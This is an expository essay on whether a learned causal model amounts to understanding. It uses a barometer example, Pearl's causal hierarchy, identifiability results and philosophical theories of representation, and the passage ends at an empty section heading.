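# Whether a learned causal model amounts to understanding

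## The question and the concepts it needs

A causal model describes which things in a domain cause others, by what rule, and with how much left to chance. Epidemiologists, economists and engineers write such models by hand. A machine-learning system can also acquire one, or something close to one, without anyone writing in the rules. Such a system is a learned model, meaning that training has fitted its internal settings to data. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a system with a good enough causal model thereby understands its domain. Some think it could have a perfect model and still not understand.

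Observers rarely see the model itself, so they infer it from its output. Keyon Vafa, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, remarked in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that when a thing speaks and writes proofs as humans do, people naturally assume it must also have a mental model of the world as humans do. It is then easy to conclude that it understands. Either inference can be wrong. A model may fit everything anyone has observed and still be wrong about what would have happened had things been different. Some argue that even a model that gets this right may fall short of understanding.

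### A barometer in three equations

*Probabilistic Causation* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an example that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave in 1969. When the air pressure over a region falls, the mercury in a barometer drops, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. Someone who watches only the barometer repeatedly sees a low reading followed by a storm. If a cause were whatever regularly comes before an effect, the drop in the mercury would cause the storm.

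Some numbers make the case precise. Give the barometer a needle. Let L be 1 on a day of low pressure and 0 on a day of high pressure, let N be 1 when the needle points to low, and let S be 1 when a storm comes. Low pressure has probability 0.5. The needle reports the pressure and the weather follows it, but each fails to do so one time in ten, and the two failures have nothing to do with each other. Three equations hold all of this:

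- L = U_L, where U_L is 1 with probability 0.5.
- N = L if U_N = 0, and N = 1 − L if U_N = 1, where U_N is 1 with probability 0.1.
- S = L if U_S = 0, and S = 1 − L if U_S = 1, where U_S is 1 with probability 0.1.

A set of equations of this sort is a structural causal model. Every variable has one equation, with the variable on the left and its direct causes on the right. The U terms are chance factors that represent everything the model leaves out, such as a sticking needle or a front blowing in from the sea. Given values for the chance factors, the equations determine every other variable, so a probability distribution over the chance factors gives a probability for every combination of pressure, reading and weather.

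In the second equation the pressure causes the needle's reading, not the reverse, even though algebra would let one solve the equation for the pressure. The difference shows up when somebody intervenes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines intervening on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Moving the needle with a finger is an example. To represent this in the model, one replaces the needle's equation with N = 1, leaves the equations for L and S unchanged, and solves again. This is written do(N=1). Pumping air out of a sealed case around the barometer would also count, since the needle drops without affecting the weather outside. A fall in the region's pressure would not count as an intervention on the needle, because it also affects the storm separately. Randomised drug trials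 use the same idea, where a coin toss replaces whatever normally decides who takes the drug.

Counterfactual questions take one more step to answer. They are about how a case that has already happened would have gone had something been different. One first infers from what happened which values the chance factors probably had in that case, then replaces the equation for the variable one imagines to be different, and finally recomputes everything downstream using the inferred chance factors. The inference has to come first because the evidence comes from the actual case, in which nobody intervened.

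### Three kinds of question

An observational question is about which things occur together, such as how likely a storm is when the needle reads low. Given a low reading, the pressure is low with probability 0.9, and a storm then follows with probability 0.9. In the remaining tenth of cases, the needle is wrong, the pressure is high, and a storm follows with probability 0.1. So P(S=1 | N=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same calculation gives a storm probability of 0.18 when the needle reads high.

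The needle helps predict storms only because the pressure affects both. When the pressure is known to be low, the probability of a storm is 0.9 whatever the needle shows. Hans Reichenbach, who worked out the first full probabilistic theory of causation, called this pattern screening off. Once the common cause is known, one effect no longer helps predict the other.

An interventional question asks what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. If someone pushes the needle to low, its position carries no information about the air, so the probability of a storm stays what it was before anyone looked: P(S=1 | do(N=1)) = 0.5. Observing the needle at low, by contrast, raises the probability to 0.82. This difference can matter for what a person ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the same structure, in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman both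 eat bananas and suffer migraines. Given that she has eaten a banana, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65. If she makes herself eat one regardless of the deficiency, the probability is 0.26, the same as if she made herself abstain, so avoiding bananas would not reduce her risk.

Seeing and setting a variable sometimes give the same probability. Nothing in the causal model influences both the pressure and the storm, so P(S=1 | L=1) and P(S=1 | do(L=1)) are both 0.9. A test that varied only the pressure would therefore not show whether the model being tested can distinguish the two kinds of question.

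A counterfactual question is about a particular past day. Suppose that on Tuesday the needle read low and a storm came. Would the storm have come if somebody had held the needle at high? Two histories fit the evidence. Either the pressure was low and both the needle and the weather followed it, which has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, or the pressure was high and both departed from it, which has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. To answer the question, hold the needle at high by setting N = 0, and recompute the weather in each history. In the likely one, the pressure is still low and the weather still follows it. In the unlikely one, the pressure is still high and the weather still departs from it. The storm comes in both, so the answer is yes, with certainty.

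So the chance of a storm when the needle is at high is 0.18 if we only observe it there, 0.5 if we put it there, and 1 if we imagine it held there on a day when we know a storm came.

The same procedure gives a less obvious result for the pressure. Had the pressure been high on Tuesday, a storm would have come only in the freak history, which accounts for 0.005 of the total 0.41, or 1 in 82. This is much lower than the interventional probability of 0.1, which comes from setting the pressure high on a day about which we know nothing. The counterfactual probability is lower because it takes into account Tuesday's low reading and storm, which together are evidence that the weather was following the pressure that day.

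### World models

AI researchers who discuss understanding usually speak of world models and seldom of structural causal models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world, on which they can try out an action before taking it. Early programs relied on brittle hand-written rules. Quanta Magazine credits deep learning with reviving Craik's idea, because neural networks could build an approximation of their training environment by trial and error.

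Researchers disagree about what the term "world model" covers. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, use what they take to be the prevailing sense, an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses a broader definition that includes any learned representation of aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. The Shanghai team distinguishes two traditions, one that values world models for revealing the entities and mechanisms behind what a system observes, and another that values them for predicting plausible futures from the present. The team wants prediction to serve understanding, arguing that a system may generate convincing futures and still be useless for science or control.

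A world model is not necessarily a causal model. "After a low reading, expect a storm" is a rule about how states change that is right 82% of the time, and the definition Gupta and Pruthi adopt does not obviously rule it out. Zhu's distinction between passive and action-conditioned models helps somewhat. A passive model learns regularities from observation, which it can use to answer observational questions. An action-conditioned model predicts how the environment responds to what an agent does, but these predictions are interventional only if the actions in the training records were not themselves responses to something hidden. If people had adjusted the needle only after looking at the sky, the records would link the adjustment to storms just as misleadingly as they link the reading to storms.

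Other writers include causation in the definition. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes the world models in human heads as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work" that capture causal structure. She also describes a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can help a user answer. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised replies. A map of the solar system can show which planet is nearest the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with planets on arms, can show tomorrow's positions. Only a simulator that includes gravity can compute how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier.

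### What "causal structure" can mean

The orrery has causal structure in one sense and lacks it in another. Its gears move its model planets, whose motions match those of the real planets. But gears don't move the real planets, and no adjustment to the orrery corresponds to adding mass to the Sun. Claims that a trained network "has causal structure" are ambiguous in the same way, and the barometer example helps distinguish three things they can mean.

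One causal claim is that the network's own parts cause its outputs, which is true of every network. The smallest network that could forecast storms from a barometer needle has a single input, a weight of about 3.03, an offset of about −1.52, and a function that converts the weighted input plus the offset into a probability. Changing the input from 0 to 1 raises the forecast from 18% to 82%. This is a causal relation inside the network, and an engineer can verify it by intervening on the input. But nothing in the network corresponds to air pressure, so anyone who read its wiring as a model of the weather would wrongly conclude that the needle causes storms.

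A more demanding claim is that the network's parts mirror the parts of the domain. Suppose a larger network trains on records of all three variables and develops three internal units, one active when pressure is low, one when the needle reads low, and one when a storm comes. Researchers look for such correspondences by probing, which means fitting a simple read-out that recovers a fact about the domain from the network's internal activity, and probing would find them here. Suppose the network also uses these units to fill in whatever is missing from a record. Given a low needle, it activates the pressure unit to the right degree, then the storm unit, and forecasts a 0.82 chance of a storm. If the input instead describes a needle that someone has pushed down, and the network processes it like any other low needle, the pressure unit activates again and the forecast is still 0.82, when it should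 be 0.5. The network is then wrong about what depends on what, even though it has a counterpart for each part of the domain.

The third claim is that the network represents what causes what in the domain. Such a network would drop its forecast to 0.5 for a pushed needle and keep it at 0.9 for a pressure that someone has forced down, and it would do both because something in it encodes that pressure drives the needle and the needle drives nothing. Correct answers alone don't establish this, because one could train the gap-filling network on the single extra item "pushed needle, 0.5", and it would then answer that question from memory, like Andreas's look-up table. A handful of correct answers to interventional questions is evidence that a network represents causes, but weak evidence if similar questions were in the training data. Theories of representation face the hard problem of explaining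 what makes an internal state stand for a causal relation rather than merely help to produce the right number.

Only a network that represents causes has a causal model of its domain in the sense that matters for understanding. If researchers alter a network's internal state and its output changes, they have shown that the state plays a causal role in the network. But showing that the network represents causes in the world requires further evidence about how its answers change when a question describes an intervention in the world.

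### Facts, events and domains

"Understanding" is also ambiguous in at least one way that matters here. Someone can learn single facts from an almanac, such as that a storm came on Tuesday or that storms follow low barometer readings 82% of the time. Beyond knowing such facts, they may understand why Tuesday's storm came. They may also understand the domain, which means understanding how pressure, instruments and weather are related across all cases, including days when the barometer's needle sticks.

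Someone can understand a domain without understanding why a particular event in it happened. Suppose that on Wednesday the pressure was high and a storm came anyway. A forecaster who has all three equations, with every number correct, can work out that U_S was 1, which means that the cause lay outside the model. She understands the domain about as well as those equations allow, but she doesn't know why Wednesday's storm happened. Her neighbour, who knows no meteorology, hears from a sailor that the storm blew in off the sea, and so has at least the beginning of an explanation for that one event.

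Philosophers distinguish general causation ("smoking causes lung cancer") from actual causation ("Jill's smoking caused her cancer"). A claim of actual causation implies that both the cause and the effect occurred, and it is hard to derive even from a correct set of equations. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. Billy was ready to throw if she did not, and his rock would have broken the window too. Suzy's throw caused the window to break, even though it would have broken without her throw. Refined definitions handle this case by holding Billy's inaction fixed while varying what Suzy does, but no definition so far matches people's judgements in every case. A complete causal model of a situation therefore does not by itself settle why a particular thing happened. Most of the dispute over learned models concerns the understanding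 of a domain, and evidence about single explanations, let alone single facts, bears on it only indirectly.

### Two claims in place of one

The idea that a causal model amounts to understanding contains two claims, which need separate arguments because refuting one would not refute the other. The sufficiency claim is that any system with a correct causal model of a domain understands that domain. The necessity claim is that no system understands a domain without such a model. "Correct" has to mean correct on observational, interventional and counterfactual questions, since a model that was right only about observational questions would be like the gap-filling network. A system that had a correct model but didn't understand the domain would refute sufficiency, and a system that understood the domain without such a model would refute necessity.

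The claim that a correct causal model is necessary for understanding is plausible only with two qualifications. It applies only to domains that have causes, which excludes subjects such as prime numbers. And the model only has to be accurate enough for the level of detail in question, since meteorologists understand the weather without a model that is correct in every detail. This second qualification makes understanding a matter of degree.

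Several well-known researchers have linked world models to understanding in different ways. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, suggested in a 2022 position paper, which Gupta and Pruthi quote, that world models like those humans and many animals learn may be the remedy for unreliable machines. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and founder of DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023) that large language models build complex enough models of the world that "to some extent, they do understand the world." Mitchell calls the word "understanding" ill-defined but says having mental world models is "one thing that seems key to human understanding". Gupta and Pruthi reject the link and hold that a system could have a world model and still lack what humans have when they understand a domain.

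Ng argues that having a model is sufficient for some understanding. His main example is a network trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello, whose internal activity appeared to capture the position on the board. He does not address in his letter whether such a network has a causal model or only parts that mirror the board. Mitchell's remark is explicitly about humans and leans towards the view that a model is necessary for understanding. LeCun's hypothesis about what machines lack is also closer to a claim of necessity than of sufficiency. Gupta and Pruthi argue against sufficiency, but they do not claim that AI systems cannot understand. They add that such systems may come to understand through mechanisms quite unlike world models, so they are not defending necessity either.

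Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, most clearly state the doubt about whether causal models are necessary for understanding. They write that researchers have long treated concepts, in the form of causal mental models, as the units of understanding in human cognition. They then ask whether statistical correlations on a vast enough scale could produce abilities functionally equivalent to human understanding, and whether it would still make sense to call those correlations spurious. They leave the question open. It matters because a system with enough correlations might be hard to distinguish from one with a causal model, at least until it met a situation its correlations did not cover.

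Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that, for a broad class of decision problems, learning an approximate causal model is necessary and sufficient for choosing well across a large set of changes to the environment. Their theorem connects causal models with reliable behaviour. Concluding that such a model amounts to understanding requires a further premise, that understanding a domain is the same thing as behaving reliably in it, which is a philosophical claim that no theorem about decisions can establish.

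## How a model can fit every observation and be wrong about what would have happened

When a system learns only by watching, several causal models can fit all of its observations and still give different answers to other questions. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. Observations alone leave questions about interventions open. Experiments can answer those questions, but they still leave counterfactual questions open.

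### A weather log without the pressure

Suppose a weather station records the barometer needle and the storms but never the air pressure. If the three barometer equations are true, then over a long log, 41% of days will have a low reading and a storm, 41% a high reading and no storm, 9% a low reading and no storm, and 9% a high reading and a storm.

A system trained on this log could arrive at a model with only two equations:

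- N = U_N, where U_N is 1 with probability 0.5.
- S = N if U_S = 0, and S = 1 − N if U_S = 1, where U_S is 1 with probability 0.18.

In this needle model, the needle causes the storm. The model reproduces the log exactly: half of all days have a low reading and 82% of those have a storm, so 41% of days have both. It is also a proper structural causal model, so one can set the needle and recompute the weather. Setting the needle to low gives P(S=1 | do(N=1)) = 0.82, but the true figure is 0.5. A town that trusted the model might clamp its barometer at high and expect storms on 18% of days, but it would still have them on half of all days.

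Another thousand years of records would not expose the mistake, because they would make the four percentages more precise and both models would still match them. Researchers usually test a trained system on records they kept back from training, and the two models would get the same score on that test.

Predicting one intervention correctly is also weak evidence that a model will predict others correctly. In another model that fits the log, the storm causes the needle to drop. This model correctly gives a 0.5 chance of a storm after someone pushes the needle. But if someone could start a storm without affecting the pressure, the model would give a 0.82 chance of a low reading, when the true chance would be 0.5.

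The log narrows the answer somewhat. On 41% of days the needle read low and a storm came, and on 9% it read low and no storm came. Holding the needle at low on those days would have changed nothing. On the other 50% the needle read high, and the log does not show whether a storm would have come if someone had pushed it down. Storms might have come on anywhere from none to all of those days, so P(S=1 | do(N=1)) lies between 0.41 and 0.91. For every value in that range, some causal model fits the log perfectly.

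Adding a column for the pressure helps only partly. Given the pressure, the needle no longer helps to predict the storm, so there is no reason to think that it causes storms directly. It could still cause them indirectly, by changing the pressure. In a chain model of this kind, the needle reads low half the time, the pressure matches the needle nine times in ten, and the weather matches the pressure nine times in ten. This model gives every combination of pressure, needle and storm the same frequency as the true model does, and it again puts the probability of a storm under do(N=1) at 0.82. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through a closely related pair of models, two chains that run in opposite directions. With an error rate of 0.1 in each link, their formulas give 0.82 for one chain and 0.5 for the other. People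 know that the needle doesn't affect the pressure, but they could not have learned this from a log like this one.

### Two treatments that no trial can tell apart

Experiments can settle the dispute about the needle. If the station's staff push it to low on a hundred randomly chosen days, the true model predicts about 50 storms and the needle model about 82. Counterfactual questions are harder, and even a perfect experiment can't answer some of them. The following example is a slight variant of one from Bareinboim and colleagues.

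Suppose a coin toss decides whether a patient gets a treatment (X=1) or not (X=0), and Y=1 means the patient survives. A chance factor U, which is 1 for half of the patients, stands for everything other than the treatment that affects survival. In the no-effect model, Y = U, so the treatment affects nobody. In the reversal model, Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ, so the treatment changes everyone's outcome.

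| Chance factor | Survival in the no-effect model | Survival in the reversal model |
|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0 untreated, 0 treated | 0 untreated, 1 treated |
| U = 1 | 1 untreated, 1 treated | 1 untreated, 0 treated |

In the reversal model, the treatment saves half of the patients and kills the other half. In both models, half of the patients survive with the treatment and half survive without it, so no trial, however large, can distinguish the two. But the models give opposite answers about whether a treated patient who survived would have survived without the treatment. The probability is 1 in the no-effect model, where her U must have been 1, and 0 in the reversal model, where her U must have been 0. The models disagree just as completely about whether the treatment killed a patient who died, which a court would want to know.

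The question is about both outcomes for the same patient, but each patient supplies only one, from one arm. Withholding the treatment from the same woman next month would help only if her U had stayed the same, which is a further assumption. Unlike the weather log, the trial doesn't narrow the answer at all. If a fraction r of patients respond as in the reversal model and the rest as in the no-effect model, the survival rate is still 0.5 in both arms. The probability that the treated survivor would have survived untreated is then 1 − r, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

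### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these examples are typical, in a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. They name the hierarchy after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three layers are the answers to observational, interventional and counterfactual questions.

The theorem concerns true models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. For such a model, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every structural causal model over the same variables that matches the true model on the whole lower layer also matches it on the whole higher layer. Data from the lower layer would then be enough to answer every question in the higher one. According to the theorem, the models for which any such collapse occurs form a set of measure zero.

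In the informal version of the theorem, "almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has probability 0 of having a collapse. Models that agree on every counterfactual question count as one, and each is represented by a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Together, the models fill a region of a many-dimensional space. Those with a collapse take up no volume in that region, much as a line takes up no area on a page.

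For every causal model, another model matches all its observations but gives a different result for some intervention. If some variable in the true model causes another, one can always write a rival with the same observed frequencies in which a single hidden factor fixes every variable and intervening on one never changes another. If nothing in the true model causes anything else, one can write a rival with a causal link that the records do not reveal. The needle model is such a rival for the two-column log. The hidden link need not produce a correlation. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a case in which treatment and recovery look unrelated in the records, yet treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.75.

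Interventions can sometimes establish counterfactuals, mainly where a cause determines its effect without any chance. If a lamp lights every time someone turns the switch on and never otherwise, experiments show what would have happened on each occasion. Such cases have measure zero in the mathematical space of possible models, but that does not mean they are rare in practice, and people build many machines to work this way.

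The theorem also puts no lower limit on how much the rival models disagree. Bareinboim and colleagues show that interventional answers do not determine counterfactual ones by adjusting a medical example without changing any observational or interventional probability. The probability that a patient would survive whether or not someone induced high blood pressure still shifts by 0.005. An error of that size would not matter for many purposes. The needle and reversal treatment examples show that the error can also be very large, and the theorem alone does not determine whether a given learner's error will be small or large.

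### Neural networks do not escape

A large enough neural network can approximate any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines mathematically whether such a network, trained on plenty of data, would therefore find the true causal model by itself. It defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which each equation is a neural network and each chance factor is a random number between 0 and 1. Engineers can train such a model on data and intervene on it by replacing one of its networks with a constant.

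The team proves that for every structural causal model over variables with finitely many values, some neural causal model matches it on all three layers. But the hierarchy theorem also applies to neural causal models. For almost every true model, there are neural causal models that match it perfectly on observations but make different predictions about interventions. A perfect fit to the observations therefore gives no reason to prefer the right network to these others.

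The gap-filling network failed because it treated a pushed needle like any other low needle. A neural causal model handles the push correctly, but if training has produced the needle model, it applies the correct procedure to the wrong equations and still returns 0.82. A system can therefore have a full causal model, with equations that describe causes and a way to intervene on them, and still be wrong about what depends on what.

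The theorem is about what a perfect fit guarantees, so a trained network may still be right. When many rules fit the data, a learner's inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule it tends to settle on, may favour the true one. The theorem also applies only to systems that learn purely from passive observation. A robot that pushes things and watches what happens has interventional data. Researchers disagree about how to classify text, which often reports the results of experiments.

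### What makes an answer identifiable

An answer is identifiable if every model compatible with the data and one's assumptions gives that answer. The models can disagree about other things, so an answer can be identifiable even when the full model is not. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe causal inference as a science that requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright put the same point as "no causes in, no causes out".

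The most common assumption is a causal graph, a drawing with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Suppose the station now records all three variables and a meteorologist supplies the graph, with one arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm. The effect of pushing the needle then follows from the log, without anybody touching the needle:

- Among days with low pressure and a low reading, a storm comes with probability 0.9.
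- Among days with high pressure and a low reading, a storm comes with probability 0.1.
- Over all days, low and high pressure each have probability 0.5, so P(S=1 | do(N=1)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Statisticians call this adjusting for a common cause. P(S=1 | do(N=1)) is the sum of P(S=1 | N=1, L=l) × P(L=l) over the values l of the pressure. The observational figure of 0.82 weights the same two storm rates by 0.9 and 0.1. A push doesn't change how often each pressure occurs, so the weights become 0.5 and 0.5.

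The result depends on the graph being correct, and the calculation cannot show whether it is. If the chain model were true, so that the needle drove the pressure, the log would be identical and the same calculation would still give 0.5, but pushing the needle would bring a storm with probability 0.82.

Adjustment can work even when an important cause goes unrecorded. In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. Doctors give the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, and only patients with a natural resistance to the disease develop high blood pressure. Nobody records the resistance. But the doctors' choices depend only on blood pressure and chance, so sorting patients by blood pressure is enough:

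| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Not high | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

Weighting the rows by their share of all patients gives 25% survival if everyone takes the drug and 40% if nobody does. Giving everyone the drug would therefore lower survival, even though the drug looks beneficial in the raw records. A model that had learned only the raw association would recommend the drug to everyone.

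Xia and colleagues show that a known graph makes every interventional answer identifiable when each chance factor affects only one variable and is independent of the others. This condition fails when the log omits a common cause. For such cases, they devised a test that trains two neural causal models on the same data, each built to respect the graph. Training pushes one model towards the highest interventional probability that still fits the data, and the other towards the lowest. The answer is identifiable only if the two models reach the same probability, which is then the answer. A perfect version of this test would end at 0.41 and 0.91 on the two-column weather log, given a graph that allows both a hidden common cause and an arrow from needle to storm.

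A graph can also help with counterfactuals. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, imagine a casino with three slot machines, which pay out 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. A data scientist suspects that the casino reads each customer's mood, predicts which machine he will choose, and gives that machine the 40% payout. Customers then win 40% of the time, and they would still win 40% of the time if a die chose their machine. But in her model, a customer who chose machine 2 would have had a 60% chance on machine 0. If the casino ignores its customers' moods, that chance is 40%. Records and trials cannot show which model is right. A graph rules out her model if it has no hidden factor linking the choice of machine to the payout.

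The same graph fits both treatments, with the coin toss and an independent U each allowed to affect survival. Telling the treatments apart requires a different kind of assumption, one about the form of the equation for survival. If the treatment never harms anyone, for example, then equal survival rates in the two arms mean that it never helps anyone either, and the treated survivor would have survived anyway. A pharmacologist may have good reasons to assume this harmlessness, but she cannot get them from the survival rates in the trial.

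### How far one must go beyond the observations

Several papers from 2026 try to measure the gap between fitting every observation and being right about what would have happened. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) proves that ideal testing rules out every candidate model except those that agree with the truth on every experiment one can run. If experiments are costly and the method trades accuracy against cost, more models may be impossible to tell apart in practice.

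The missing information can be measured in bits, the number of yes-or-no facts one would still need. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) starts from a family of simple models in which one variable is a fair coin and every other variable copies another variable. The copying forms a tree with the coin at its root. Every tree produces the same records, in which all the variables are 0 half the time and all are 1 the other half. With ten variables, there are a billion possible trees. They differ only when someone intervenes, because setting a variable to 0 also sets everything downstream of it to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged.

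A second family of models leaves more room for ambiguity. A version with 21 variables has one coin, ten middle variables that copy it, and ten outer variables. An outer variable is 1 only if the coin and all the middle variables with arrows to it are 1. There are 100 possible arrows from middle to outer variables, and again the records are the same whichever of them exist. If the arrows are random, Emadi's result implies that a learner that only observes has at most a 1 in 2^100 chance of recovering all the answers about interventions, however much data it has. Ten experiments, one for each middle variable, are enough to recover them, provided that each is repeated until its outcome frequencies are exact. Setting a middle variable to 0 forces every outer variable it points to to be 0, so each experiment shows which of that variable's ten possible arrows exist.

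Emadi built these worst cases to make the gap as large as possible, and they depend on variables that copy each other perfectly. If every combination of values sometimes occurs, the chance factors are independent, and the graph is known, the missing information about interventions shrinks to a constant number of bits, however many variables there are. Hidden common causes can bring the gap back even when the graph is known. Emadi also constructs models whose counterfactuals still differ after every possible experiment that sets variables to fixed values, and this gap grows with the number of variables.

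*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) measures distance rather than bits. It scores each intervention by how far it departs from the observed state. The lowest score at which two models give different answers is their separation cost. The models give the same answers for every intervention that scores lower, but once higher-scoring interventions are included, at least one model will sometimes be wrong.

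The team also proves a minimum error for any learner that only observes. If two models fit the same data, the learner gives the same answer whichever is true, so its errors in the two cases must add up to at least the difference between the models' answers. In the barometer example, the true model gives 0.5 for the pushed needle and the needle model gives 0.82. A learner that answered 0.66, the midpoint, would be off by 0.16 in either case, and any other answer would be further off in one of them.

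The researchers trained networks on images of three handwritten digits in coloured ink. One digit acts as a pointer that selects the left or the right digit, and the correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, digits of 5 or more were always reddish and lower digits greenish, so a rule about colour and a rule about shape gave the same label to every image. After training on 60,000 such images, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers recoloured or swapped single digits, the networks gave a different label from the shape rule on 26% of the edits, because they had learned the colour rule. When one digit in ten in the training images had a random colour, the error on edited images fell to 3% as the training set grew.

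The same paper offers a way to find out which rule a network follows. The method starts with every candidate model that fits the observations, runs an intervention for which some of their predictions differ, discards the models that the result contradicts, and repeats. It stops when no intervention below a chosen cost can separate the remaining models. If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining model correctly predicts the result of all interventions below that cost, including those nobody ran. Above that cost, their predictions could still differ for any intervention. Across 15 networks, built so that a single internal unit summed up each digit, the method took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

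The guarantee fails if the true model is not among the candidates. The researchers built three more networks that bypassed a unit on which every candidate relied, then allowed interventions on that unit. With the larger of two testing budgets, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. The procedure tests only points on which the candidates disagree, and here they all shared a mistake. Twenty further random interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

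## What makes a model's output a claim about how things could have been

The one-input network that forecasts storms from a barometer takes 1 for a low reading and 0 for a high one. A user can also enter 2, and the network then returns a 99% chance of a storm. No position of the needle corresponds to 2, so this forecast cannot be right or wrong.

Suppose instead that a user enters 1 after a colleague has pushed the needle to low. The network returns 82%, but the true chance of a storm is 50%. One could call this output a false claim about pushed needles. One could also say that it isn't a claim about pushed needles at all and that the user misapplied the network, as someone would who used a Dover tide table to look up tides in Sydney.

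Programs return outputs even for cases nobody has observed, so an output isn't necessarily a claim. A claim represents things as being a certain way, and is false if they aren't that way. An output that merely continues a pattern may fail to match what happens, but it can't be false, because it doesn't represent things as being any particular way.

Chatbots complicate this because they write in English. If a chatbot prints "The storm would have come anyway", the sentence is true or false regardless of what produced it, because English speakers have settled what the words mean. It is a separate question whether anything inside the chatbot is about storms. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate the distinction with a person who knows no French and recites French sentences phonetically. She has beliefs, but it is debatable whether the sentences mean anything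 when she says them. A language model might instead produce meaningful sentences without having any internal states that are about the world. The dispute over whether a model's outputs are claims or mere continuations concerns those internal states.

### Knowledge, commitment and luck

A commitment, such as a forecast, can be wrong, but it amounts to knowledge only if it is right and not right by luck. Nobody can know something false, so real knowledge can't literally be "knowledge that could be wrong". A forecaster who was sure of a storm that never came did not know that it would come. Bertrand Russell gave an example of being right by luck, in which a man looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. The man has a true belief about the time, but he doesn't know the time.

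A learned model can also be right by luck. The model in which the storm causes the barometer needle to drop gives the correct answer about what would happen if someone pushed the needle, even though it has the causes wrong. A correct answer about what could have been is therefore not enough for knowledge. The system must be committed to the answer, and whatever makes that answer correct must also give correct answers in similar cases.

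### An argument in four steps

One argument concludes that no model trained to match data has any such knowledge:

1. A state represents something only if it can misrepresent it.
2. The only standard of correctness for a model trained to match data is the data.
3. So the model's outputs about cases outside the data are neither right nor wrong.
4. So it has no knowledge of what could have been.

The network's forecast for tomorrow can surely be wrong, but the argument as it stands implies that it can't, because tomorrow's weather is also outside the data. Defenders of the argument can reply that "the data" means records of the same kind as those in training. There will be such a record of tomorrow's weather, but there will never be one of what would have happened on Tuesday if someone had held the needle at high.

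Most philosophers who work on representation accept that it requires the possibility of error. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without a fire is not an error. Fred Dretske built a theory of representation on this idea of information. He held that a state carries the information that something is so only if, under the right background conditions, the state makes it certain, so information cannot be false. To allow for error, Goldstein and Levinstein explain, he tied what a state represents to the information it carried at the end of a learning period. The state can then misrepresent if it later occurs when the thing it represents is absent.

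Without some way to settle what a state represents, it is hard to say that it is ever in error. Suppose a hiker thinks "deer" when she sees a deer and also when she sees a distant cow. She may have mistaken the cow for a deer, or her thought may mean "deer or distant cow" and be true both times. The same difficulty affects a network that reads a pressure gauge and has a unit that becomes active when the pressure is low. If a finger on the needle also activates the unit, the unit may be misrepresenting the pressure, or correctly representing "low pressure or a finger". Jerry Fodor proposed that the error is the case that depends on the other. Painted mules make people think "zebra" only because zebras do. By this test the finger produces an error, because it activates the unit only through the connection that training built between low readings and low pressure.

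The premise that the data are the only standard rests on how training works. Training compares each output with a record and adjusts the network's settings to shrink the difference. It does not penalize a bad answer about pushed needles if no record contains a pushed needle. The records may also fit several rules. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit both the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slitted pupils. The two rules give different answers for a cat with folded ears, and the earlier pictures do not determine which answer would be a mistake.

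To address this problem, Budding borrows a notion of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies. On this account, a system tacitly knows a rule if the rule describes an internal structure that causes the system's behaviour, even if nobody wrote the rule in. Researchers can look for such structures by altering a network's internal activity. This could show which rule the network follows, but an error is a departure from the rule it ought to follow, and finding a structure doesn't establish which rule that is.

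The claim that the data are the only standard faces a strong objection. Natural selection shaped human brains, and its only criterion was reproduction. If the criterion that shapes a system were the only standard for its states, a person's belief about a storm would be correct only to the extent that it helped her have children. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar objection to those who call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that only reproduce statistical patterns in text. Human thinking also involves much statistical learning, and few people conclude that humans understand nothing.

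### Functions that come from training

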